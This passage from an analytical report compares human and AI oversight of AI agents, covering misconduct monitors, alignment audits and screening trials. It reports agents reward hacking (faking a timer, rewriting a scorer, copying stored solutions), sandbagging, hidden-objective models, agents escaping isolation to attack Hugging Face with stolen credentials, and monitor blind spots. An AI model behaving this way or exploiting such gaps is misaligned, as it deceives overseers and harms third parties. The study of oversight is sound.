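Those models are now several generations old, and later research has clarified the conditions for success. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when the supervisor and the student knew different things, so a supervisor can be useful without being very accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no supervisor. It searches for a set of labels that is consistent according to the model, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on the reference labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The method can only bring out distinctions that the model already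 makes, so it would not teach a grader a company's own rules.

An expert's random mistakes therefore need not hold back a grader that has learned the relevant facts elsewhere, but the grader may copy mistakes that follow a pattern. Such copying is more likely when the supervisors are human. A large model may find no pattern in a small model's mistakes, but people make mistakes for reasons that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing is well equipped to learn. Burns and colleagues list this as one way their experiment differs from the real problem.

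The formula also needs correct answers, both to train the comparison model and to run the final test. When experts are the best judges available, nobody has those answers, so nobody can calculate the share recovered. A company can get some evidence by experimenting with less skilled judges, for example by training a grader on the verdicts of average programmers and testing it on defects that the experimenters planted.

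### Why agreement cannot show that a grader is better

Suppose a grader and an expert disagree on 30 of 100 pieces of work. The agreement rate is 70% whether the expert or the grader was right in all 30 cases, so it can't be used to tell which of them was more accurate.

A grader that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may be more accurate than any one of them, or it may have learned the preferences they share. In *GDPval*, experts often favoured Claude's work for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A grader that learned to reward tidy slides would match the experts' verdicts more often without catching any more wrong figures. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader could learn any bias that resulted.

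Showing that a grader outperforms experts requires answers that do not depend on the experts' opinion. Planted errors are one source, as in the silent-defect experiment, because the experimenter knows where the defect is and people and machines can search the same code for it. The choice of defects matters greatly, since the share people fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Planted defects may also differ from those that agents produce by accident. A grader may also flag a real flaw that nobody planted, which will look like a false alarm unless someone investigates.

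Checking graders against later outcomes avoids this artificiality. A company can wait to see whether the code fails in use or the sales forecast comes true, then check who predicted it. This can take months, and the company normally learns the outcome only for work it accepted. If a grader rejects good work, nobody will find out unless the company sometimes uses rejected work anyway.

Formal checks return results immediately, but they cover only what someone specified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a test can confirm that a program gives the right output for a given input. All the silent defects had passed a set of automatic checks.

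Where none of these is available, researchers can still learn from the disagreements. People can often confirm a mistake easily once someone points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves, and this is probably true of the errors that judges overlooked in the Open Proof Corpus. For each proof on which GPT-5 and a human judge disagreed, a new panel could read both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the model, then decide who was right. If the panel sided with GPT-5 in most cases, that would be evidence that it judges proofs better than a single expert, which its 90.8% agreement cannot show.

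## Experiments on detecting misconduct by AI agents

An agent's log is a less complete record than a written proof. It lists the commands the agent ran, but a reviewer may have to guess whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Researchers have run several large tests of AI monitors on such logs since 2025 but have seldom tested people on the same logs, so there is less evidence about human accuracy on this task than in medicine or text detection.

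### Natural and prompted examples

Two of these tests used MALT, a collection of logs that METR published in October 2025. The logs, which include examples of misconduct, come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

The natural examples come from agents that misbehaved without being instructed to. METR looked for suspicious scores, searched the logs for words associated with cheating, and had a model pick out further candidates. People then read each reward-hacking log before METR included it. Earlier labelling had also turned up some agents that gave up too soon. On a task that people and other models had completed, one agent stopped after using about half its token budget.

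METR also looked for natural cases of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, and found none. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have given the answer away, so METR had a second model edit those mentions out. METR applied the same editing to every log with written reasoning and found no mistakes in the hundred it checked.

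| Type of log | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Natural |
| Giving up with resources left | 32 | Natural |
| Other behaviour of interest | 49 | Natural |
| Sandbagging or sabotage | 1,505 | Prompted |
| Harmless, checked by a person | 1,014 | No misconduct found |

Some logs have more than one label, so the natural rows add up to slightly more than the number of natural logs. About 90% of the logs with misconduct are prompted.

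Nearly all the reward hacking is natural and nearly all the sandbagging is prompted, so a monitor's scores on the two are hard to compare. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that a real saboteur might be subtler. The natural examples are realistic but few, and none shows severe sandbagging.

Some labels also depend on interpretation. METR counts a log as containing misconduct if the agent attempted misconduct, even if the attempt failed, and an agent can give up early for harmless reasons.

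### What the monitors caught and missed

METR's monitors were general-purpose models with a written prompt and no special training. Each read a log in sections, with the opening messages repeated for context, and gave the log a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason for the score. The best monitor, GPT-5, achieved AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% figure comes from only about a hundred examples, so the true rate could be from about 79% to 92%. METR had also put little effort into improving the prompt, and a better one might have raised both figures.

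Some of the missed cases would be obvious to a person. In one log, an agent had to make a program run faster. It changed the clock that the scoring script read, so time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. A monitor built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave this log a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

The evidence was in the log, and o4-mini could presumably recognize that faking a clock is cheating, so it seems to have overlooked the evidence. Any competent engineer would spot the false clock, but a forecaster who concluded from this that o4-mini would spot it too would have been wrong. The same prediction would probably have been right for a more careful monitor.

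### The same test a year later

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. A company would have needed a different prompt to use either one as a monitor, however accurate the model might have been.

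At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one log that every model flagged, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. It rewrote the scoring function to pass every answer, and explained in its reasoning that the official scorer would then treat every submission as correct.

Detection of reward hacking had improved from 87%, but detection of sandbagging had barely changed from 78%. That fits METR's view that some sandbagging cannot be detected from a log. But two measurements a year apart are not enough to show that detection of sandbagging has plateaued, and the lack of improvement could also be due to a vague definition of sandbagging rather than missing evidence.

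More capable models can also be harder to monitor. AISI tracks the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. MALT's logs come from models from 2025 or earlier, so a 2026 monitor's score on them measures how well it detects misconduct by older agents, and may overstate how well it would detect misconduct by 2026 agents.

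### Measuring how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that it is not feasible to catch nearly every case of misconduct with current monitors, because attempts to catch more cases also produce more false alarms. But they consider monitors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

An estimate doesn't require the monitor to be right about each log, as long as its error rates are known. If p is the share of logs with misconduct, the monitor flags a share

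f = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for p gives

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% flags 6.5% of a company's logs. The estimated share of logs with misconduct is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. Most of the flags are false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 logs, but the formula corrects for them.

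The weak point is the false-positive rate. A measured rate of 5% on MALT's 1,014 harmless logs is compatible with a true rate from 3.8% to 6.5%. At 3.8%, the estimated share of misconduct would be about 3.5%, and at 6.5% it would be zero. The rate could also differ on the company's own logs, which may look nothing like METR's tasks. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best when misconduct is fairly common, or when people check a random sample of the flags. It also holds for comparisons. If the same monitor flags 6.5% of logs one month and 9% the next, and its error rates have not changed, misconduct has become more common by about 3 percentage points.

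AISI presents its figures for how often models cheat in its evaluations as lower bounds. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how often the monitor missed cheating that people had identified.

An estimate of this kind applies only to the conditions in which the agents worked. Google DeepMind researchers built an automated audit called Gram, which places agents in simulated coding and research jobs with opportunities for sabotage. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) report that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the simulated runs. The sabotage rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. The 2% to 3% figure therefore does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

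### Misconduct that people did not notice

Nearly all these tests score monitors against human labels, so misconduct that people missed is either absent from the data or labelled as harmless.

Suppose agents misbehaved in 200 logs and people found the misconduct in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 that people found and 20 of the 100 they missed. Its measured true-positive rate is 90%, but it caught 110 of the 200, or 55%. If any of the 20 logs that only the monitor caught are in the collection, they will count as false alarms. The test therefore overstates how much misconduct the monitor catches overall and hides any ability to catch misconduct that people cannot.

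MALT's prompted examples avoid part of this problem, because METR knew what it had told the agent to do. But people reviewed every log labelled as misconduct, and the prompted behaviour was often obvious, so MALT probably contains few cases of misconduct that a careful reader would miss.

The labels do not give a human baseline either. METR's staff had found the natural cases with the help of odd scores, word searches and a model, which is easier than reviewing a long log with no hint that anything is wrong. For *hacktrace*, the outside annotator agreed with 97% of the existing labels. The annotator made every final decision but had a language model to help read the code, so the 97% does not show how well a person would do alone.

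Search tools can have a large effect. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that breaks agents' logs into single actions, groups similar ones, and highlights those that one set of agents takes much more often than others. The tool only suggests where a person should look, and does not decide whether an action is misconduct.

Using it, the researchers discovered that agents on a programming test called Commit0 were copying the original solutions from the project's stored history, which nobody had reported before. Each discovery in the study took less than ten minutes of human review and required reading at most 12 actions. After the test's maintainers removed the stored history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

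An AI judge had failed on a similar case, in which an agent looked up a solution in this way on another programming test. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, described the action as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. It could read the command but lacked the information that looking at the history counted as cheating on this test. People using the tool noticed the pattern because one group of agents did it far more than the others, and the judge had no such comparison. Adding descriptions of discovered exploits to the prompts of weaker judges raised their AUROC by up to 0.065 on another set of logs.

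The most informative experiment would give unaided human reviewers and AI monitors the same logs, with misconduct planted in them. We know of no such study, although one may exist. Forecasts about automating this task therefore lack an expert score measured under the same conditions as the monitor's.

Even that experiment's result would depend on the planted cases. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI once used ranged from 0.5% to 23.0%, depending on how the test cases were made.

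### Comparing detectors with human reviewers

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it addresses a narrower question than misconduct. In the experiment, agents received school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time. Automatic detectors that used fixed rules rather than AI models then labelled each log. One detector recorded whether the agent had checked the calculator's result.

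One of the researchers reviewed 90 logs, 81 of which could be compared with this detector's results. The detector and the researcher agreed on 67 of the 81, or 82.7%. This rate is less impressive than it sounds because the researcher found real checking in only 6 of those logs. The published counts imply the following table.

| | Researcher: agent checked | Researcher: agent did not check |
|---|---|---|
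| Detector: agent checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: agent did not check | 2 | 63 |

Chance would produce about 75.8% agreement, so kappa is 0.29. The detector reported 16 times that an agent had checked, and it was right 4 of those times. A detector that always answered "did not check" would have agreed with the researcher on 75 of the 81 logs, or 93%.

Most of the errors occurred because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Better rules could correct this.

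Better rules may not be enough, however, because people also disagreed about what counts as checking. Two annotators who had not seen any labels reviewed 40 randomly chosen logs, and their agreement with each other was only 0.29. The detector's agreement with one of them was 0.28 and with the other −0.18. The detector's low score may therefore reflect an unclear question as much as a bad detector. The automatic label for whether the final answer was correct matched both annotators on every log.

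For these two questions, human agreement would have been a good guide to how well the detector agreed with people. Two questions are far too few to generalize from, and a language model might have judged the checking differently from a fixed rule. The first researcher could also see the automatic labels and often confirmed all of a log's labels in one step, so the 82.7% is probably too high.

High overall agreement between two AI judges can be misleading, because they may agree much less on some kinds of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two models judge whether agents had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On one family of tasks, where the data contained nothing to learn, kappa was only 0.52 because the judges had different thresholds for treating a result as noise.

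People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers had chosen difficult runs, including many on which the judges disagreed. Excluding unclear runs, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 (76%). When the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label on 18 of 23 (78%), so their agreement barely raised the chance that people would agree too. With so few runs, the true rates could be much higher or lower, and some of the human labels may be wrong because the cases were difficult.

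### Auditing a model for hidden aims

Some misconduct is easier to find by questioning a model than by reading its logs. In a hidden-objective audit, researchers train a model to pursue an aim that it doesn't disclose, and an auditor who doesn't know the aim has to find it. Because the researchers planted the aim, they can score the auditor's answer without relying on what other people noticed.

Marks and colleagues gave human teams this challenge in 2025. That July, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described automated agents that attempted the same problem. One agent could question the model, analyse its training data and inspect its internal activity. According to a summary of the paper, this agent succeeded in 13% of investigations on its own, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations. Another agent, which tried many situations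 to provoke odd behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The challenge measures success rates more precisely for agents than for people. An agent can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times, but a human team can investigate a model only once before it knows the answer, so the precision of the human rate depends on how many teams are willing to spend the time. The gain from pooling resembles the result for doctors' diagnoses, where groups did much better than their individual members. A forecast based on one attempt by one agent would have greatly underestimated what a company could achieve by running many agents.

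*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent working alone with a person using the same agent's results. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. The agent tested all five, using about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does similar audits before Anthropic releases a model, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

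The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but this is still one auditor's result on five models. The agent's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

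The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and notes on individual conversations, but it lost that information when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. For example, if 20 of an audit's 2,000 conversations show clear sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

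A human expert's advantage in this audit is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine could do the work. The agent was already good at judging a single conversation, and a program could easily select the worst conversations for a second look. The harmless models in the test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the three saboteurs harder to identify. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model, their average scores alone would have been enough to identify all of them.

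This sabotage was done openly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a harder contest, from December 2025, in which one team prepared models that deliberately underperformed and another team tried to identify them. The auditors could not reliably distinguish these models from harmless ones. This result and Bowman's support opposite forecasts about whether auditing can be automated, although both come from skilled people auditing models for sabotage or underperformance. The results differ because the misconduct was not equally visible, and a company can't know in advance how visible it will be in the models it is about to audit.

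Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. They ran an automated investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator succeeded about 37% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 13%, because the investigator could name up to ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right.

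The investigator reliably found behaviours that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that appeared only in certain situations. For example, one model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator that never mentions Anthropic gets only normal replies, and a human auditor reading the same conversations would not find the behaviour either.

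In other cases, the investigator had tools that reliably produced output pointing to the hidden behaviour, but used them too rarely, followed false leads, or mistook revealing behaviour for an accident. Some participants in the silent-defect experiment made a similar mistake.

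## Evidence from systems in use

Before handing a review task to a machine, an organisation could measure how accurately people do it and check that the machine does at least as well in ordinary use. Breast-cancer screening in Sweden roughly followed this order. American hospitals adopted a widely used sepsis alarm before independent researchers had published a large test of it. AI companies use other models for most of the review of their agents, and no published study shows how well people do that work.

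### Breast-cancer screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In 2019 Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 past examinations. The system's AUROC was 0.84, and the radiologists' average was 0.81. The MASAI trial then tested a later version of the same system on women attending ordinary screening.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each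 group after 19 exclusions.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (true-positive rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase the rate of these cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was below the 20% limit, so the AI-supported method passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

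The rise in sensitivity makes the improvement look larger than it is. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Given the reported sensitivities, screening found about 338 and 262 cancers, respectively. AI support therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if screening misses just as many dangerous ones. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

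The saving in work is clearer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every mammogram in the group without AI got exactly two readings, the AI group averaged about 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly one mammogram in eight still went to a second radiologist.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports dropping most second readings, but it did not test letting the software alone clear a woman.

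### What made the trial possible

The same trial also measured the radiologists' own accuracy. An interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 would be hard to interpret by itself, because the rate depends on the women's ages and the time between screenings. Random assignment made the two groups alike in these respects, so the double-reading group provided a human baseline for the same population in the same years. That baseline was the standard the new method had to meet, but nobody could have predicted from the 73.8% that AI support would reach 80.5%.

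The researchers could also check decisions without relying on the radiologists' judgment, because a dangerous tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it, whatever the radiologist or the software decided. These outcomes took years to appear, and the trial had to be large because they are rare. With 5,000 women in each group, the researchers could have expected only about nine interval cancers per group, too few to compare.

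An AI company seldom has anything like an interval cancer to count, because sabotage that its monitor misses may never come to light.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

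Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, whereas Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct.

Wong and colleagues also compared the alarm with what doctors were already doing. The alarm flagged 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already given most of those 843 patients antibiotics in time. It flagged only 183 patients, or 7% of all those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated promptly. A hospital that had checked its doctors' performance first would have known how little an alarm of this quality could help.

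Epic later overhauled the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own patients before using it.

In a 2024 study of the original model, Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, close to guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood that doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The model apparently relied on the suspicions reflected in these orders, so it was least useful before doctors suspected an infection, when a warning would have helped most. If doctors had waited for the alarm before suspecting sepsis,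 they would have placed the orders later, and the model's accuracy would probably have fallen further.

### Who reads the flags at AI companies

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to estimate how much people still read.

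Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so they inferred it from the monitors' flags. The monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand, and about 100,000 transcripts a week. The weekly total must then be between

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

People read about 50 transcripts a week, which is one in every 1 to 2 million overall and about one in every 2,000 of those flagged. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document that gives the figure of 50, a second automated stage removes the flags it classifies as false alarms, and researchers who specialise in controlling AI agents read the rest.

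The estimate is rough. It covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the figures come from two documents published at different times, so they may not describe the same weeks. It also leaves out the attention engineers give their own agents during ordinary work. However, some of the company's agents are not monitored, and counting their transcripts would make the share that people review even smaller.

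Reading a tiny share of transcripts may be enough. If the automated stages passed on every real case of misconduct and nothing else, 50 readings a week would be enough as long as misconduct occurred in no more than about one transcript in 2 million. But outsiders cannot tell how close the system comes to that. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions), but not how many of those flags pass the later filters. A filter that discards nearly all flags could easily discard a real case.

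OpenAI's figures are similar. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts and went to staff for review, and many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. A thousand is 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million, the range Pistillo and colleagues give.

OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is the closest either company has come to publishing a comparison with people, but the comparison is weak. Employees may notice only blatant misconduct, as GovAI warns, so a monitor could flag everything they report and still miss all subtle misconduct. The employees were also not reviewing a fixed set of transcripts, so their reports do not provide a human baseline.

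### Why review moved to machines

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the monitors' flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that come before it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Either company may have results it has not published. But going by the public record, neither had a measured human score to compare its monitors against, so neither could have automated review on the grounds that its monitors did better.

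Volume and cost explain the decision better. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per transcript, reading Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, and reading 50 million transcripts would take more than 200,000. That would be impractical however accurate human reviewers proved to be in a test. People also slow the agents down. Anthropic says that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a strong reason to remove people from any step it can.

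Speed matters for catching misconduct too. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A more accurate monitor would not have shortened this delay, because it came after detection. A sudden rise in flags could make such delays much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

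The companies may soon let outsiders check more of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of its agents among the things the company will report to the public. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Monika_j and Hobbhahn propose claims for such evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect agents operating outside the company's control.

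### The Hugging Face investigation

The volume of work can force people to rely on machines even when they believe a person would do it better. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

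OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records at its offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the material available to them included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

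The investigators used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and spent about $400,000 in usage credits. They called these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts' judgement was also poor. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model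 made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that their AI analysts had lied.

Checking the analysts was difficult because their reports ran to more than a thousand pages, and short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without the surrounding context. The team could run some checks where it could obtain a correct answer. For example, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 agent actions, and the investigators used these to test their method of reconstructing the times of all the others.

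METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. METR did not measure human accuracy on the task, but if its belief is correct, the investigators delegated the work to AI that was less accurate than they would have been. They still considered AI help essential. Without it, they would have had to leave nearly all the transcripts unread, and they said a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible".

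### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organisation can measure its reviewers' accuracy without waiting for real misconduct to come to light, by planting cases with known answers among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this for AI companies and cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they do not know alongside real patients' samples, and can face sanctions if they do not take part.

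Apollo Research has already planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing the whole system would mean following planted cases all the way to a human decision. The share it catches is

share caught = c × m × s × h

where c is the share of planted cases that the monitor covers, m the share of those it flags, s the share of the flags that survive later filtering, and h the share of the survivors that a person recognises as misconduct. Suppose these are 90%, 80%, 70% and 90%. Every stage looks respectable, but the system catches only 45% of the planted cases. A company that published only the monitor's score would report 80%.

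GovAI recommends that companies publish how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. The second figure would show how well reviewers do on cases a monitor has already flagged, but not how well they would do alone, because the flag and an AI summary show them where to look. To measure how well they do alone, a company would have to send some planted transcripts straight to reviewers, without warning and mixed with ordinary ones. The ordinary transcripts are needed because a reviewer who escalates everything would catch every planted case.

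The tests do not have to be large. If reviewers caught all of 50 planted cases, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Adding five planted cases a week to the 50 cases that Anthropic's reviewers already read would provide 260 planted cases in a year, enough for a much tighter estimate.

Planted cases can make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting also makes bad cases more common, which makes them easier to notice. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A company should therefore keep planted cases rare, even though this makes the measurement slower.

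Making the planted cases realistic is harder. An airport can copy weapons that people have tried to carry onto aircraft. AI companies have a growing record of agents caught misbehaving, but no examples of sabotage that succeeded without anyone noticing, which is what reviewers most need to recognise.

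## How to forecast a particular oversight task

An organisation that plants known cases among its reviewers' ordinary work can measure how many the reviewers catch. To forecast whether a machine could do the job, the organisation also needs to know how accurate the machine would have to be, why its reviewers miss cases, and where correct answers would come from. The table gives a procedure for collecting this information. Evidence supports most of the steps, but the procedure as a whole is untested, because nobody seems to have published forecasts about oversight tasks and then checked them.

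| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task and the threshold | Strong, since scores vary widely with the test cases |
| 2. Measure people on the machine's inputs | Strong for high human scores, weak for low ones |
| 3. Find out why people miss cases | Partly inference |
| 4. Check whether the truth can be known without human judgement | Strong |
| 5. Count the labelled examples | Strong for models trained from scratch, weaker for general-purpose models |
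| 6. Ask whether the cases will adapt | Strong that accuracy falls, inference about how fast |
| 7. Run a small learning-curve test | Strong if future cases resemble the test cases |
| 8. State a probability and a date | Mostly inference |

### What accuracy would be enough

A forecast needs a question that specifies the inputs, the kind of misconduct or mistake, the source of the test cases, and the true-positive and false-positive rates that would count as success. Whether AI will be able to "review code" is too vague to forecast, because the answer depends on which code, which defects and how much time.

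Those rates should come from costs. If p is the share of bad cases, L the loss from missing one, and c the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per case is

review cost + p(1 − TPR)L + (1 − p) FPR c

Suppose 0.1% of a company's logs contain misconduct and each false alarm costs $50. Human reviewers cost $50 per log, catch 60% of the bad logs and flag 2% of the good ones. A machine costs 10 cents per log, catches 80% and flags 5%.

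| Cost per log | L = $100,000 | L = $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $100 | $10,000 |
| People only | $91 | $4,051 |
| Machine only | $23 | $2,003 |
| Both, acting on a flag from either | $62 | $854 |

With the smaller loss, human review barely saves more than it costs, and the machine is cheaper than people as long as its true-positive rate stays above about 12%. With the larger loss, missed cases make up nearly all of the cost, so the machine must catch about 60% of cases, as people do. Human accuracy is therefore a sensible standard for the machine when a miss would be disastrous, but far too strict when a miss costs little and human review is expensive.

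The last row assumes that people and the machine make independent errors, so only 8% of bad logs are missed by both (0.4 × 0.2). If so, keeping the human reviewers is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $425,000. If people miss everything the machine misses, keeping them costs about $50 more per log and catches no additional bad logs.

Errors can also be correlated across logs. Every copy of a monitor has the same blind spots, so an agent that finds one can exploit it repeatedly, and a hundred such misses might do far more than a hundred times the harm of one. The formula omits this, so it overstates the automated monitor's safety.

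### Measuring people and diagnosing their errors

The human baseline should use the same cases and inputs as the machine's test, which can make it expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. Reviewing logs is cheaper. At $50 per review, three people could each read 300 logs for $45,000. If 100 of those logs were bad and a reviewer caught 60, the reviewer's true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

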